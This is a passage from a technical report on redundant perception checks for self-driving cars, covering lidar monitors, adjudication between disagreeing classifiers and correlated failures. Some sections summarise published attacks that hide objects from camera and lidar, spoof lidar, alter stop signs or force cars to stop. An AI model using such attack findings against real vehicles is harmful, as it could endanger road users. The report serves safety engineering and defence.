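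The team tested this on recorded drives with 3,046 relevant objects, all within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The main detector, PointPillars, is a neural network that also uses lidar. It reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold the designer chooses.

| Threshold | Missed, detector alone | False detections, detector alone | Missed, with monitor | False detections, with monitor |
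|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

The four remaining objects were mostly hidden behind closer vehicles, and the monitor did detect those vehicles. The improvement matters because the main detector had missed a cyclist in plain view at a threshold of 0.3. But at 0.5, the monitor raised the number of false detections from 9 to 62. Some came from overhanging branches or spray behind another car, and braking for spray could cause an accident.

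The networks mainly reduce false detections. With them, the monitor missed four objects and made 59 false detections. Without them, a sensitive height rule also missed four objects but made 539 false detections, while a stricter height rule made 41 but missed 15 objects.

These results may be optimistic because the test frames came from the same drives as the training frames. The test supports using a different algorithm, but it doesn't show what happens when the lidar fails, because the main detector and most of the monitor depended on the same lidar. For this reason, Buerkle and colleagues recommend using other sensors in parallel.

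### An obstacle check with a speed limit

Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, wanted a guarantee instead of a measured success rate. They paired Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, with a simple safety layer. The safety layer uses a geometric algorithm to group lidar points into obstacles, without needing to classify them, and compares these with the objects that Apollo has found. If Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes.

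Because the algorithm contains no neural network, the team could work out when it must succeed. With the simulated lidar they used, it always detects an obstacle *x* metres away if the obstacle's height in metres is at least

0.037*x* − 0.034

The back of a saloon car, taken as 0.75 metres high, meets this condition up to about 21.2 metres away. The car must be able to stop within that distance, which limits its speed to

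*v* = −*aL* + √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*)

where *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the delay before braking and *D* is the stopping distance available. With *a* = 7.5 m/s², *L* = 0.01 seconds and a safety margin of 10 centimetres, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same formula gives about 47 km/h.

In a simulator, the team made Apollo's detection fail and started the car at eight speeds and ten distances from a stationary vehicle, running each combination ten times. Below the speed limit, the safety layer did as well as a car that began emergency braking immediately, which was the best possible result without steering around the obstacle. The team excluded a few other runs in which the car left the road.

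The guarantee depends on the lidar beams returning from the first thing they hit. Fog can prevent this, and can impair the cameras at the same time. Bansal and colleagues suggest reducing the speed limit to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog, which would leave the car at walking pace. They exclude deliberate interference with the lidar. The safety layer also doesn't intervene if Apollo detects an obstacle but steers badly, because it can't judge which route would be better.

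### What lidar, radar and maps can add for signs

Lidar can confirm that a plate stands at the roadside, but it generally can't show what is printed on the plate. If the beams are 1 degree apart vertically, they are 35 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, so only two or three rows of points land on a 75-centimetre stop sign. Lidar also records how strongly each point reflects, but so few rows are too coarse to show a word. Radar, which uses radio echoes, can measure the distance to a metal sign but can't detect the message printed on it.

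A map can supply the missing information. If it lists a stop sign at the next junction, the car can expect one even when the camera detects nothing or reads a speed limit. The map may be out of date, though, especially at roadworks. If 1 in 200 signs has changed since the survey (an invented figure), the fleet that encounters a million signs would get 5,000 disagreements from the map alone. Map inaccuracies at road edges also caused some of the false alarms from Intel's monitor. If the map maker used a neural network to read the signs, the map may contain that network's mistakes.

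The entries below are deductions from what each source measures, not test results.

| Source | Sign the camera missed | Misread sign | Phantom sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth from motion | May reveal an unexplained plate | No help | Can expose a picture on the road, but not easily one on a wall |
| Lidar | May reveal an unexplained plate | Little help | Can show that there is no separate plate |
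| Radar | May register a metal object | No help | May show that there is no object |
| Current map | Lists the missing sign | Lists the correct label | Lists no sign there |

An obstacle monitor might still prevent a collision after the car misses a stop sign. It may brake for a lorry crossing the junction if the lidar detects the lorry early enough, although the car would already have broken the rules by entering the junction.

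### Attacks that defeat camera and lidar together

A sticker attack on the camera should leave lidar almost unaffected, but a change to an object's shape affects both sensors.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, made objects that systems combining cameras and lidar failed to detect. They tested three types of object in 100 recorded driving scenes each, and the systems missed them more than 90% of the time. The researchers knew how these systems worked, but the objects also went undetected about 75% of the time by fusion systems they weren't designed for. When the team placed a 3D-printed object in front of a real vehicle's lidar, the software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a small-scale model with both sensors, the object went undetected at 85% to 90% of the 20 positions tested. In a simulator, Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs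 and an ordinary cone in none. The collision rate comes only from simulation, because the team didn't drive a full-size car at the object with both sensors running.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked only the lidar, by feeding it false signals. Combining lidar with a camera helped against simple versions of this attack, which succeeded less than 1% of the time against some systems. An attack that took account of the surrounding objects worked on all eight algorithms tested, five of which combined camera and lidar. It could make the software report a false object, miss a real one or put an object in the wrong place.

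A single camera image doesn't determine an object's distance, so it can't contradict a false distance from the lidar. Depth estimated from motion, or a radar, could in principle supply a second measurement. Radar is a less clear choice, though, because *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, also cites an attack on radar detection.

Hallyburton and colleagues found that their attack also got past *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) and other published defences. *Shadow-Catcher* checks lidar data for the empty region behind a solid object, where the beams can't reach. It can miss a false object in an area that already has few lidar points, and it can reject a real object when a larger one stands behind it.

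Both attack studies concern obstacles, so their success rates don't apply to road signs. But the studies weaken the assumption that an attacker must defeat each sensor separately. A designer has to consider what evidence each sensor provides about the error being checked for, since two sensors may agree on an object's direction while only one measures its distance.

### Learned and classical driving stacks in one car

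Some manufacturers now apply a parallel check to the whole driving system. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has two software stacks that turn sensor data into driving decisions. One is an end-to-end AI system, which learns most of that process as a whole. The other is a safety-certified perception and planning stack, which NVIDIA also calls classical.

Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, claims that the two stacks together provide redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA similarly says in an announcement that the classical stack adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". A stack called "classical" may still contain neural networks. Its planning may follow hand-written rules, but software that finds cars and pedestrians in camera images today almost always contains learned parts, and the two stacks may share them.

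Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing body, gave the CLA its highest overall safety score of 2025. In a statement that Kani quotes, Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, credited five years of work with NVIDIA but didn't mention the two stacks. The score covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, so it isn't evidence that one stack catches the other's errors on an altered sign.

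Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's components. This may be the adjudicator, but the public descriptions don't explain how it chooses between the two stacks or how often the stacks disagree.

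## Deciding what the car does when the two disagree

If the main classifier reads a sign as "speed limit 45" and the checker reads it as "stop", at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. The car must decide what to do while it is still moving towards the junction. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) raised the same question about cars with two complete driving systems in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. They noted that the safety reports of General Motors and Waymo gave little detail on how their cars resolved such conflicts.

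The adjudicator can follow one module, take the more cautious reading, consult a third module, wait for more frames, slow the car, or hand control to a driver. Choosing among these requires some idea of what a disagreement usually means.

### Mostly ordinary mistakes

The earlier estimate of 20,000 disagreements per million stop signs assumed that the main classifier and the checker never misread the same sign. Real errors are correlated, but for now we can treat them as independent. Each module is then wrong while the other is right on 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99% of the signs, so exactly one of them is wrong on 1.98%, or about 19,800 signs.

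Even if tampering always fools the main classifier and the checker still reads 99% of tampered signs correctly, the one tampered sign accounts for only about 1 disagreement in 20,000. Making both modules ten times more accurate would raise this only to about 1 in 2,000. Without that improvement, attackers would have to tamper with about 2% of all stop signs before attacks caused half the disagreements.

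A disagreement is much better evidence that the reading is uncertain than that someone has attacked the sign. The main classifier is wrong on 1% of all signs, but on half of those where exactly one module is wrong. Where the two agree, it is wrong on about 1 in 10,000. The adjudicator should therefore treat a disagreement like an unreadable sign and not report an attack. If many cars report disagreements at the same sign, the operator has good reason to send someone to look at it, because the sign needs attention whether the cause is stickers or mud.

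### Choosing between the readings

The table compares five rules, again assuming the modules' errors are independent. It also assumes that each module misreads 1 in 1,000 other signs as stop signs, an invented figure. Any third module has the same error rates.

| The car stops if | Stop signs missed, per million | False stops, per million other signs | Response to the tampered stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
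| The main classifier reads "stop" | 10,000 | 1,000 | Drives on |
| The checker reads "stop" | 10,000 | 1,000 | Usually stops |
| Either reads "stop" | 100 | 1,999 | Usually stops |
| Both read "stop" | 19,900 | 1 | Drives on |
| Two of three read "stop" | 298 | 3 | Depends on the third module |

The car can simply follow one module, which makes sense when that module is clearly better at a particular type of sign. But the module that is more accurate on ordinary signs can be the wrong one to follow. If the main classifier misreads 0.5% of ordinary signs and the checker misreads 3%, the main classifier is right in 86% of the cases where exactly one is wrong. A designer who tunes the adjudicator on ordinary signs will then favour the main classifier, which is also the module an attacker is most likely to have targeted.

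Voting's excellent results in the table depend heavily on the third module. If that module is another neural network and the same stickers fool it, the two networks outvote the checker and the car drives on. The vote also needs a rule for ties, because three modules can give three different labels. That rule probably affected the number of serious mistakes in the three-network experiment by Gao and colleagues.

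If the car stops when either module reads "stop", missed signs fall from 10,000 to 100, but false stops nearly double. Whether that is a good trade depends on the road.

### A false stop sign on a motorway

At a quiet junction, an unnecessary stop delays the car by a few seconds, while driving through a real stop sign could cause a collision. Acting on the more cautious of the two readings is therefore safer there.

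On a motorway, a car might be travelling at 110 km/h when its main classifier mistakes a roadside advertisement for a stop sign and the checker finds no sign. If the car acts on the more cautious result and brakes at 4 m/s², it will come to rest after about 117 metres, in a lane where the drivers behind don't expect a stationary car. Törngren and colleagues list tunnels and the left lane of a motorway as places where simply stopping could be very risky.

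A designer can make this comparison explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a real stop sign applies to the car, *M* the harm of ignoring a real one and *F* the harm of stopping for a false one. Stopping does less harm on average if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose *F* is 1 at the junction and 100 on the motorway, while *M* is 100 in both places. The car should then stop at the junction if *p* is above about 1%, but on the motorway only if *p* is above 50%.

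The two readings may provide little information about *p*. If "stop" and "no stop" are the only possible answers and both modules are equally reliable, opposite readings cancel out. The adjudicator then has to estimate *p* from other information, such as a map. *p* might be 95% before a junction where the map lists a stop sign, but it is close to zero in the middle of a motorway. The adjudicator must identify precisely which road the car is on, because an exit ramp off the motorway may end at a real stop sign.

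The same approach works for other pairs of labels. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) points out that misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a limit of 30. When two speed limits conflict, the lower one is usually safer, but slowing suddenly from 120 to 30 on a motorway creates much the same danger as a false stop.

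### Waiting for more frames

A car photographs each sign many times, so the adjudicator can wait to see whether the disagreement lasts. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million.

False alarms in neighbouring frames are not independent, because the frames are almost identical. At twenty frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres between the first and third of three consecutive frames. Suppose a frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm, rising to 90% if the previous frame had one. The chance of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8,100 in a million.

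Experiments on road signs show the same problem. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network on series of pictures taken as a car approached German signs, with realistic rain, haze, dirt and other artificial defects added. The network misread 7.89% of the pictures. Using the most common label so far in each series reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth picture, partly because the sign appeared larger by then.

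If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten pictures would have been wrong less than 0.06% of the time. The actual rate was more than sixty times higher, because dirt or haze that spoils one picture usually spoils the next. Groß and colleagues also found that multiplying the error probabilities of successive pictures made the system highly overconfident. They got much better estimates by training a decision tree on properties of the whole series, such as how many earlier readings matched the current result.

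Filtering can also preserve a mistake. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested a sign reader on night-time drives in India. It keeps the last five readings of each sign and locks a label once that label is common enough and its average confidence is high enough. To replace a locked label, another label must be just as common and have a clearly higher average confidence. This raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. But when the team added its tracking, voting and filtering rules to a competing sign reader, accuracy fell from 72.90% to 66.98%, so a filter that helps one system may harm another. Mishra and colleagues also warn that a system that always gives the same wrong label gets a perfect score for consistency.

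Stickers stay on the sign throughout the approach, so they can produce a stable error. If the main classifier locks in the wrong label while the sign is still far away, later correct readings may not be confident enough to replace it. The adjudicator should keep separate histories for the main classifier and the checker and compare them, so that a locked label doesn't hide a continuing conflict. Filtering removes brief disagreements caused by motion blur and can reject a projected sign that appears for only an eighth of a second, but disagreements caused by mud or stickers will usually pass the filter.

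The faster the car is travelling, the less time it can wait before deciding. Suppose a sign becomes readable at 60 metres. At 50 km/h, stopping at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes 32 metres, which leaves 28 metres, or about two seconds, to decide. At 70 km/h, stopping at the same rate takes 63 metres, so the car would have to start braking before it could read the sign. Comparing frames taken several metres apart gives more varied views than comparing consecutive frames, but it uses more of this time.

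### Slowing down, pulling over and handing over

At a junction, slowing gently is a good first response to a disagreement. It gives the cameras more time and shortens the braking distance, and the car can speed up again if the disagreement disappears. On a motorway, slowing is safer than stopping, but repeated slowing for no visible reason can still surprise the drivers behind.

Most studies of safety monitors don't address what should happen after the alarm, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024). The usual responses are to brake hard or return control to a human driver. Braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and a handover can be dangerous when the situation requires a fast reaction. A driver who hasn't been watching the road might have two seconds to notice the alert, find a stop sign and brake. A handover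 makes more sense when the car can slow down first, or when poor visibility has caused disagreements for several minutes.

A car without a driver can call a remote operator, but the operator may not be able to fix the problem quickly. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a road assistance team eventually had to come. The incident delayed the trip by more than ten minutes.

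Ferreira and colleagues also describe ways to improve the reading. If the software can identify the cause of the problem, it may be able to remove haze from the picture or switch to a backup sensor. It can also replace two conflicting labels with a broader one that covers both, such as "vehicle" for "car" and "truck". For a road sign, "30" and "80" could become "speed limit, number unknown", and the car could then keep to the lower of its current speed and the limit on the map.

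Törngren and colleagues propose a separate safety supervisor with its own sensors and simpler software. It can drive the car for a short time and make an emergency stop or steer to the side of the road. It takes over when it detects a critical error in the main system, or when its own estimate of the risk over the next few seconds exceeds a limit and the main system hasn't responded. Under this design, a disagreement about a sign would matter only if it made the car's planned movement dangerous. The team leaves open whether the supervisor could make up for limits in the main system's perception, such as a misread sign. Simpler and more defensive perception might help, but they warn that false detections could also create new dangers.

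### Measuring harm to the whole journey

A checker with few false alarms per picture can still make a car almost unusable. Guerin and colleagues therefore score a monitor by what happens to the vehicle. They give each outcome one score for safety and another for progress on the journey, then calculate three averages:

- Safety Gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual Hazard is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
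- Availability Cost is the progress score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total harm that the original perception errors cause. Safety Gain can be negative, as it was in some of the team's drone-landing tests, where the monitor rejected a safe landing place and left only worse ones. A checker that makes a car stop on a motorway could have the same effect.

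In another test, a simulated car drove towards a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The team ran the test 53 times, adding faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels to the images. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and looked for objects that appeared suddenly. It caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors, counted image by image, and raised a false alarm on 6.5% of the images.

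The results for the whole car were much worse. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of these. It also reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%. The reduction was this large partly because the simulated car stopped instantly at the first alarm and never moved again, but it also shows how a small chance of a false alarm in each frame can add up over a drive of 220 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same framework and argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only when necessary.

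A designer could test a sign checker by simulating the same approaches to signs with and without it, then counting missed stop signs, dangerous braking and minutes lost. The simulation should include cars following behind, because a false stop on a motorway would look harmless without them.

### Provoking disagreements to stop cars

If the adjudicator stops the car at every disagreement, an attacker who only wants the car to stop can succeed by fooling the checker alone, for example by covering part of a stop sign's outline. A checker can therefore make it easier to force a car to stop, even though it makes it harder to send one through a stop sign.

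Some cautious driving software can already be made to stop when it shouldn't. Wan and colleagues looked for harmless-looking objects that would make two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, give up a manoeuvre they should have completed. They found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently. In simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles off the road left a car standing on an empty road or in front of an empty junction. These flaws were in planning and didn't involve disagreements about signs, but an adjudicator that always stops the car when the two algorithms disagree would give attackers a similar opportunity.

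The team suggests that a rival company might do this to damage a competitor's reputation, and that others might want to cause traffic jams for political or financial reasons. An attacker could also endanger people by forcing a stop on a motorway exit ramp, where sudden braking is especially risky, or by blocking the road outside a fire station.

An attacker can also overload the car's fallback by triggering alarms deliberately. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies programs that withhold a network's answer when they can't guarantee that it is robust. An attacker who had interfered with training could cause these programs to withhold answers. The paper concludes that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, even though tests on ordinary data might suggest that it will rarely be needed. In the running example, remote operators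 would receive a call at about 1 in 50 stop signs even without an attack. An attacker who altered every stop sign in one district could make every passing car call at once.

A designer can reduce the harm by limiting what the car does in response to a disagreement alone. The car might slow down, but brake hard only if the map also shows a stop sign or there is an obstacle ahead. It also needs a rule for moving on. If it is unsure about a sign at a junction, it could stop at the line, give way to other traffic and continue, as it would at a real stop sign. An attacker could still delay each car by a few seconds, but the disagreement alone would not leave it stranded.

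## Measuring how often both fail on the same input

The stopping rules compared above assumed that the main classifier and the checker make unrelated mistakes, so that both misread only 100 of a million stop signs. Real pairs fail together much more often. To measure how often, the designer has to run both modules on the same signs and count the ones both misread.

### Two error rates and a covariance

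Suppose the main classifier fails on a share *p*₁ of demands and the checker on a share *p*₂. Then

P(both fail) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance

The covariance is the amount by which coincident failures exceed what chance alone would produce. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when both modules fail on exactly the same demands:

covariance = ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

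In the running example, both error rates are 0.01, so their product is 0.0001 and the square-root term is 0.0099. A correlation of 0.6 adds 0.6 × 0.0099 = 0.00594, which brings the rate of coincident failure to 0.00604. This is about sixty times the rate under independence, and only about 1.7 times lower than the main classifier's own error rate of 0.01.

The table applies the formula to a million untampered stop signs.

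| Correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Main classifier's mistakes that the checker reads correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 19,800 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 19,602 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 17,820 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 2,575 | 14,850 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 6,040 | 7,920 | 40% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.6, disagreements fall from 1.98% of signs to about 0.79%, and an exact copy of the main classifier would never disagree with it. Anyone who judges checkers by their false alarms would therefore prefer the checker with the 0.6 correlation, although it misses sixty times as many errors as the uncorrelated one.

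The table treats every coincident failure as silent, which is right if the only answers are "stop" and "not stop". With 43 sign types, the two modules can misread the same sign in different ways, and the car still gets a warning because their answers differ. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a set of notes from the TIGARS research project, mentions 1990s studies of character recognition that found this distinction between identical and different errors important. A test log should therefore record both modules' labels for each sign, as well as whether they were right.

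Correlation can mislead when one module fails much more often than the other. If the main classifier fails on 1% of signs and the checker on 3%, the correlation can't exceed 0.57, even if the checker misreads every sign that the main classifier misreads. A correlation of 0.57 looks moderate, but here it means the checker catches none of the main classifier's mistakes. It is safer to report the share of the main classifier's mistakes that the checker also makes.

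In Machida's test on Belgian road signs, the simpler neural network also failed on 82% of the signs that the main network got wrong, which gives a correlation of about 0.56. The support vector machine failed on 72% of them, which gives a correlation of about 0.43.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Forty years ago, engineers debated whether separately written versions of an ordinary program would fail independently. The case for N-version programming depended on that assumption, which *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested.

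Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, to write the same program. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

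Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed, and the other four were right on more than 99%. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If the programs failed independently, the chance of this happening at least once in a million tests would be below one in ten billion, even if every program that failed at all had failed as often as those limits allow. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes a passage from Knight and Leveson's conclusions in which they reject independence for this problem at the 99% confidence level.

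Their explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. The programmers named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult in a questionnaire, which supports this.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. One experiment with student programmers can't show that the finding holds for all software, but Bloomfield and colleagues call it robust because experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others have reproduced it. They also point out that adding a second program still makes failure ten to a hundred times less likely on average, though this is a much smaller improvement than if the programs failed independently.

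The same pattern may be appearing in programs written by AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work in which combining programs from different AI models made their failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. It also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. Neither result concerns images, but a car maker might reasonably worry that two excellent perception networks would often fail on the same inputs.

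The experiment needed the reference program to detect shared mistakes. Some earlier researchers had assumed that an answer was correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could not find any. A car maker that collects only the disagreements from its fleet will miss shared mistakes too. To find signs that both modules gave the same wrong label, people have to label a random sample of the signs on which the modules agreed.

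### Some signs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, turned the idea of shared difficulty into a model. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a given task. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is a measure of how hard the input is. If we pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other, they both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs the system will meet, this gives

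P(both fail) = *p*² + variance of θ

where *p* is the average failure rate of a single program. The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, so independence requires every sign to be as hard as every other. No road is like that.

Suppose 1 stop sign in 60 is hard to read, perhaps because snow or a branch covers part of it. Each classifier misreads a hard sign 60% of the time and never misreads an easy one, so its overall error rate is 0.6/60, or 1%. Two such classifiers both misread 0.6 × 0.6/60 = 0.6% of all signs, which gives their errors a correlation of about 0.6. This can happen even if the two share no code or training data. Their failures on any particular hard sign are independent, so the correlation comes entirely from the same signs being hard for both.

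Adding more classifiers and taking a majority vote slightly increases the error rate in this example, because most classifiers fail on the hard signs. At least two of three classifiers fail on a hard sign with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, so the vote is wrong on 1.08% of all signs, slightly more than a single classifier. The earlier calculation with independent errors gave about 0.03%. With five classifiers, the vote is wrong on 1.14% of all signs. Eckhardt and Lee wanted their model to answer several questions, including whether more versions help.

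In the model, the rate of coincident failure also depends on place and season, as well as on the pair of modules. If twice as many signs are hard in a northern winter, each classifier's error rate doubles to 2% and the two fail together on 1.2% of signs, even though neither program has changed. A rate measured in San Diego is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in Oslo. A designer can test each condition separately, then weight the results by how often the car will meet that condition.

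Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. Because a variance can't be negative, an average pair in their model never fails together less often than independent programs would. A neural network and a shape checker come from different populations, and each has its own hard signs. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two kinds of difficulty, which can be negative. Glare might make the shape checker fail on a sign that the network reads correctly, and an unusual background might do the reverse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* attributes this more hopeful result to a theory by Littlewood and Miller. Fog is still hard for both, so a designer has to measure the pair to find out whether the shared difficulties outweigh the differing ones.

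### Two networks trained on separate pictures

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) of the University of Wuppertal published the best-known measurements for neural networks in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They trained pairs of small image networks on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and on tiny colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10). They varied whether the two networks learned from the same pictures, had the same number of layers, and got their random starting weights from the same method. They repeated every combination ten times.

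Changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference to the correlation. Using separate training pictures lowered it, but even the pairs that differed in all three ways had correlations of 0.58 on the letters and 0.65 on the photographs. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two using the formula above, assuming both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

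| Pair of networks | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything the same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters, everything different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, everything the same | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22.3% |
| Photographs, everything different | 0.65 | 66.3% | 25.9% |

So the more diverse pairs had less correlated errors, but each network was also less accurate, which cancelled the benefit on the letters and outweighed it on the photographs. The drop in accuracy is odd, because Gottschalk and colleagues say that they gave every network half of the training data, which should produce roughly equal accuracy. The comparison may therefore be less even than they intended. In any case, a designer should choose the checker that gives the lowest rate of coincident failure, even if another checker's errors are less correlated.

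They also sorted the test pictures by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most diverse pairs, the correlation was about 0.25 where the networks were least certain and close to 1 where they were most certain. Mislabelled test pictures could cause some of this, since two good networks will both seem wrong on them. If the pattern is real, though, an adjudicator gains very little safety from two confident readings that agree.

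The team then tried to train the networks to differ by adding a penalty whenever one gave a high score to the other's wrong answer. With a very strong penalty, the correlation on letters dropped below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%. A mild penalty worked better, reducing the correlation to about 0.5 and making the pair's combined answer almost one percentage point more accurate.

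Different views of the same object helped more. When five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.24. All five were still wrong together on about 3% of the digits, roughly thirty times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. These results are the most relevant to a checker with its own sensor, but turning a digit is a much smaller change than replacing a camera with lidar.

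Gottschalk and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They used tiny networks and pictures far simpler than street scenes, and they did not test road signs, attacks or non-neural checkers. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore a sensible warning value for two neural networks, but not a sound estimate for a particular car. The 0.56 from the Belgian signs is close to this value.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found that the errors of two convolutional networks on the same set of photographs were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of decision-tree methods and simpler networks. This supports using a different type of algorithm as the checker. But they trained on only 2,000 pictures, tested on 500 and deliberately didn't tune their models for accuracy. Weak models make many mistakes on easy pictures that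 other models get right, which lowers the correlation without making them good checkers.

### Ordinary signs and attacked signs need separate counts

All these correlations describe unaltered images, and the rate of joint failure under attack is a different quantity. Two modules fail together on ordinary signs mainly because the signs are hard to read, whereas under attack they fail together because the attack that fools one also fools the other, even though a person may read the sign easily.

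A checker can handle stickered signs well and bad weather poorly, or the reverse. The 18 auxiliary models built by Gürel's team corrected most of the main classifier's errors on stickered stop signs but hardly any of its errors in fog. A second network trained on thousands of snowy pictures might correctly read many of the winter signs that the main classifier gets wrong, but still misread the same stickered signs because it relies on the same brittle textures.

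Pooling the two kinds of test hides the problem. In the running example, stickers that make both modules fail every time add only one coincident failure per million stop signs to the 6,040 that already occur. A test on a representative sample of roads would not reveal it. The attacker also decides how many signs to alter and where, so the share of altered signs on a particular street could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand overnight.

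For attacked signs, the designer can take the signs that the main classifier misreads and count how many the checker misreads too. Suppose a team tests 500 attacked signs, the main classifier misreads 400, and the checker misreads 100 of those 400. The checker has failed on 25% of the successful attacks. Dividing by all 500 would give 20%, which is too low because it includes 100 attacks that didn't fool the main classifier. Correlation is the wrong statistic for attacked signs because it is undefined when an attack defeats the main classifier every time. The main classifier's results then don't vary, so the formula divides by zero.

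The team needs a separate figure for each method of attack, since many weak attacks can make the average look good. It also can't treat attacks as a random sample. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that inputs arrive at random with fixed probabilities, but an attacker looks for inputs that work. A thousand failed attacks show only how the checker handles those attacks, and an attacker who knows about the checker will try others.

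### Three million stop signs

For ordinary signs, the usual statistics do apply, and they demand a lot of data. Suppose the true rate of coincident failure is *p*. The chance of seeing none in *N* independent demands is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less, which requires about

*N* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Showing that the rate of coincident failures is below one in a million takes about 3 million demands with no coincident failure. If one occurs, the total required rises to about 4.7 million.

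A car that passes 50 stop signs a day would take 164 years to pass 3 million. A fleet of 1,000 cars could do it in two months, but only if every approach counted as an independent demand. A commuter who passes the same faded sign twice a day keeps recording the same hard sign, and twenty frames from one approach add even less new information. Someone also has to determine what each sign really was. The lowest labelling cost that Gottschalk and colleagues consider is about €0.78 a frame, or roughly €2.3 million for 3 million frames. Their estimate covers labelling whole street scenes, so labelling only the signs should be cheaper.

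Redundancy seems to offer a way around this. If the two modules fail independently, the tester only has to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 demands, then multiply the two rates. This takes about 3,700 demands per module, including a small adjustment for making two claims at once, and cuts the total testing by a factor of about 400.

But the shortcut works only if the two algorithms' failures are almost uncorrelated, which the tester still has to prove. When failures are rare, the probability of coincident failure is roughly ρ*p* + *p*². With *p* at one in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 makes coincident failure 11 times as frequent as the target of one in a million. The correlation has to be around 0.001 or lower. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, demonstrating that takes about 3.8 million demands, more than the direct test that the shortcut was supposed to replace.

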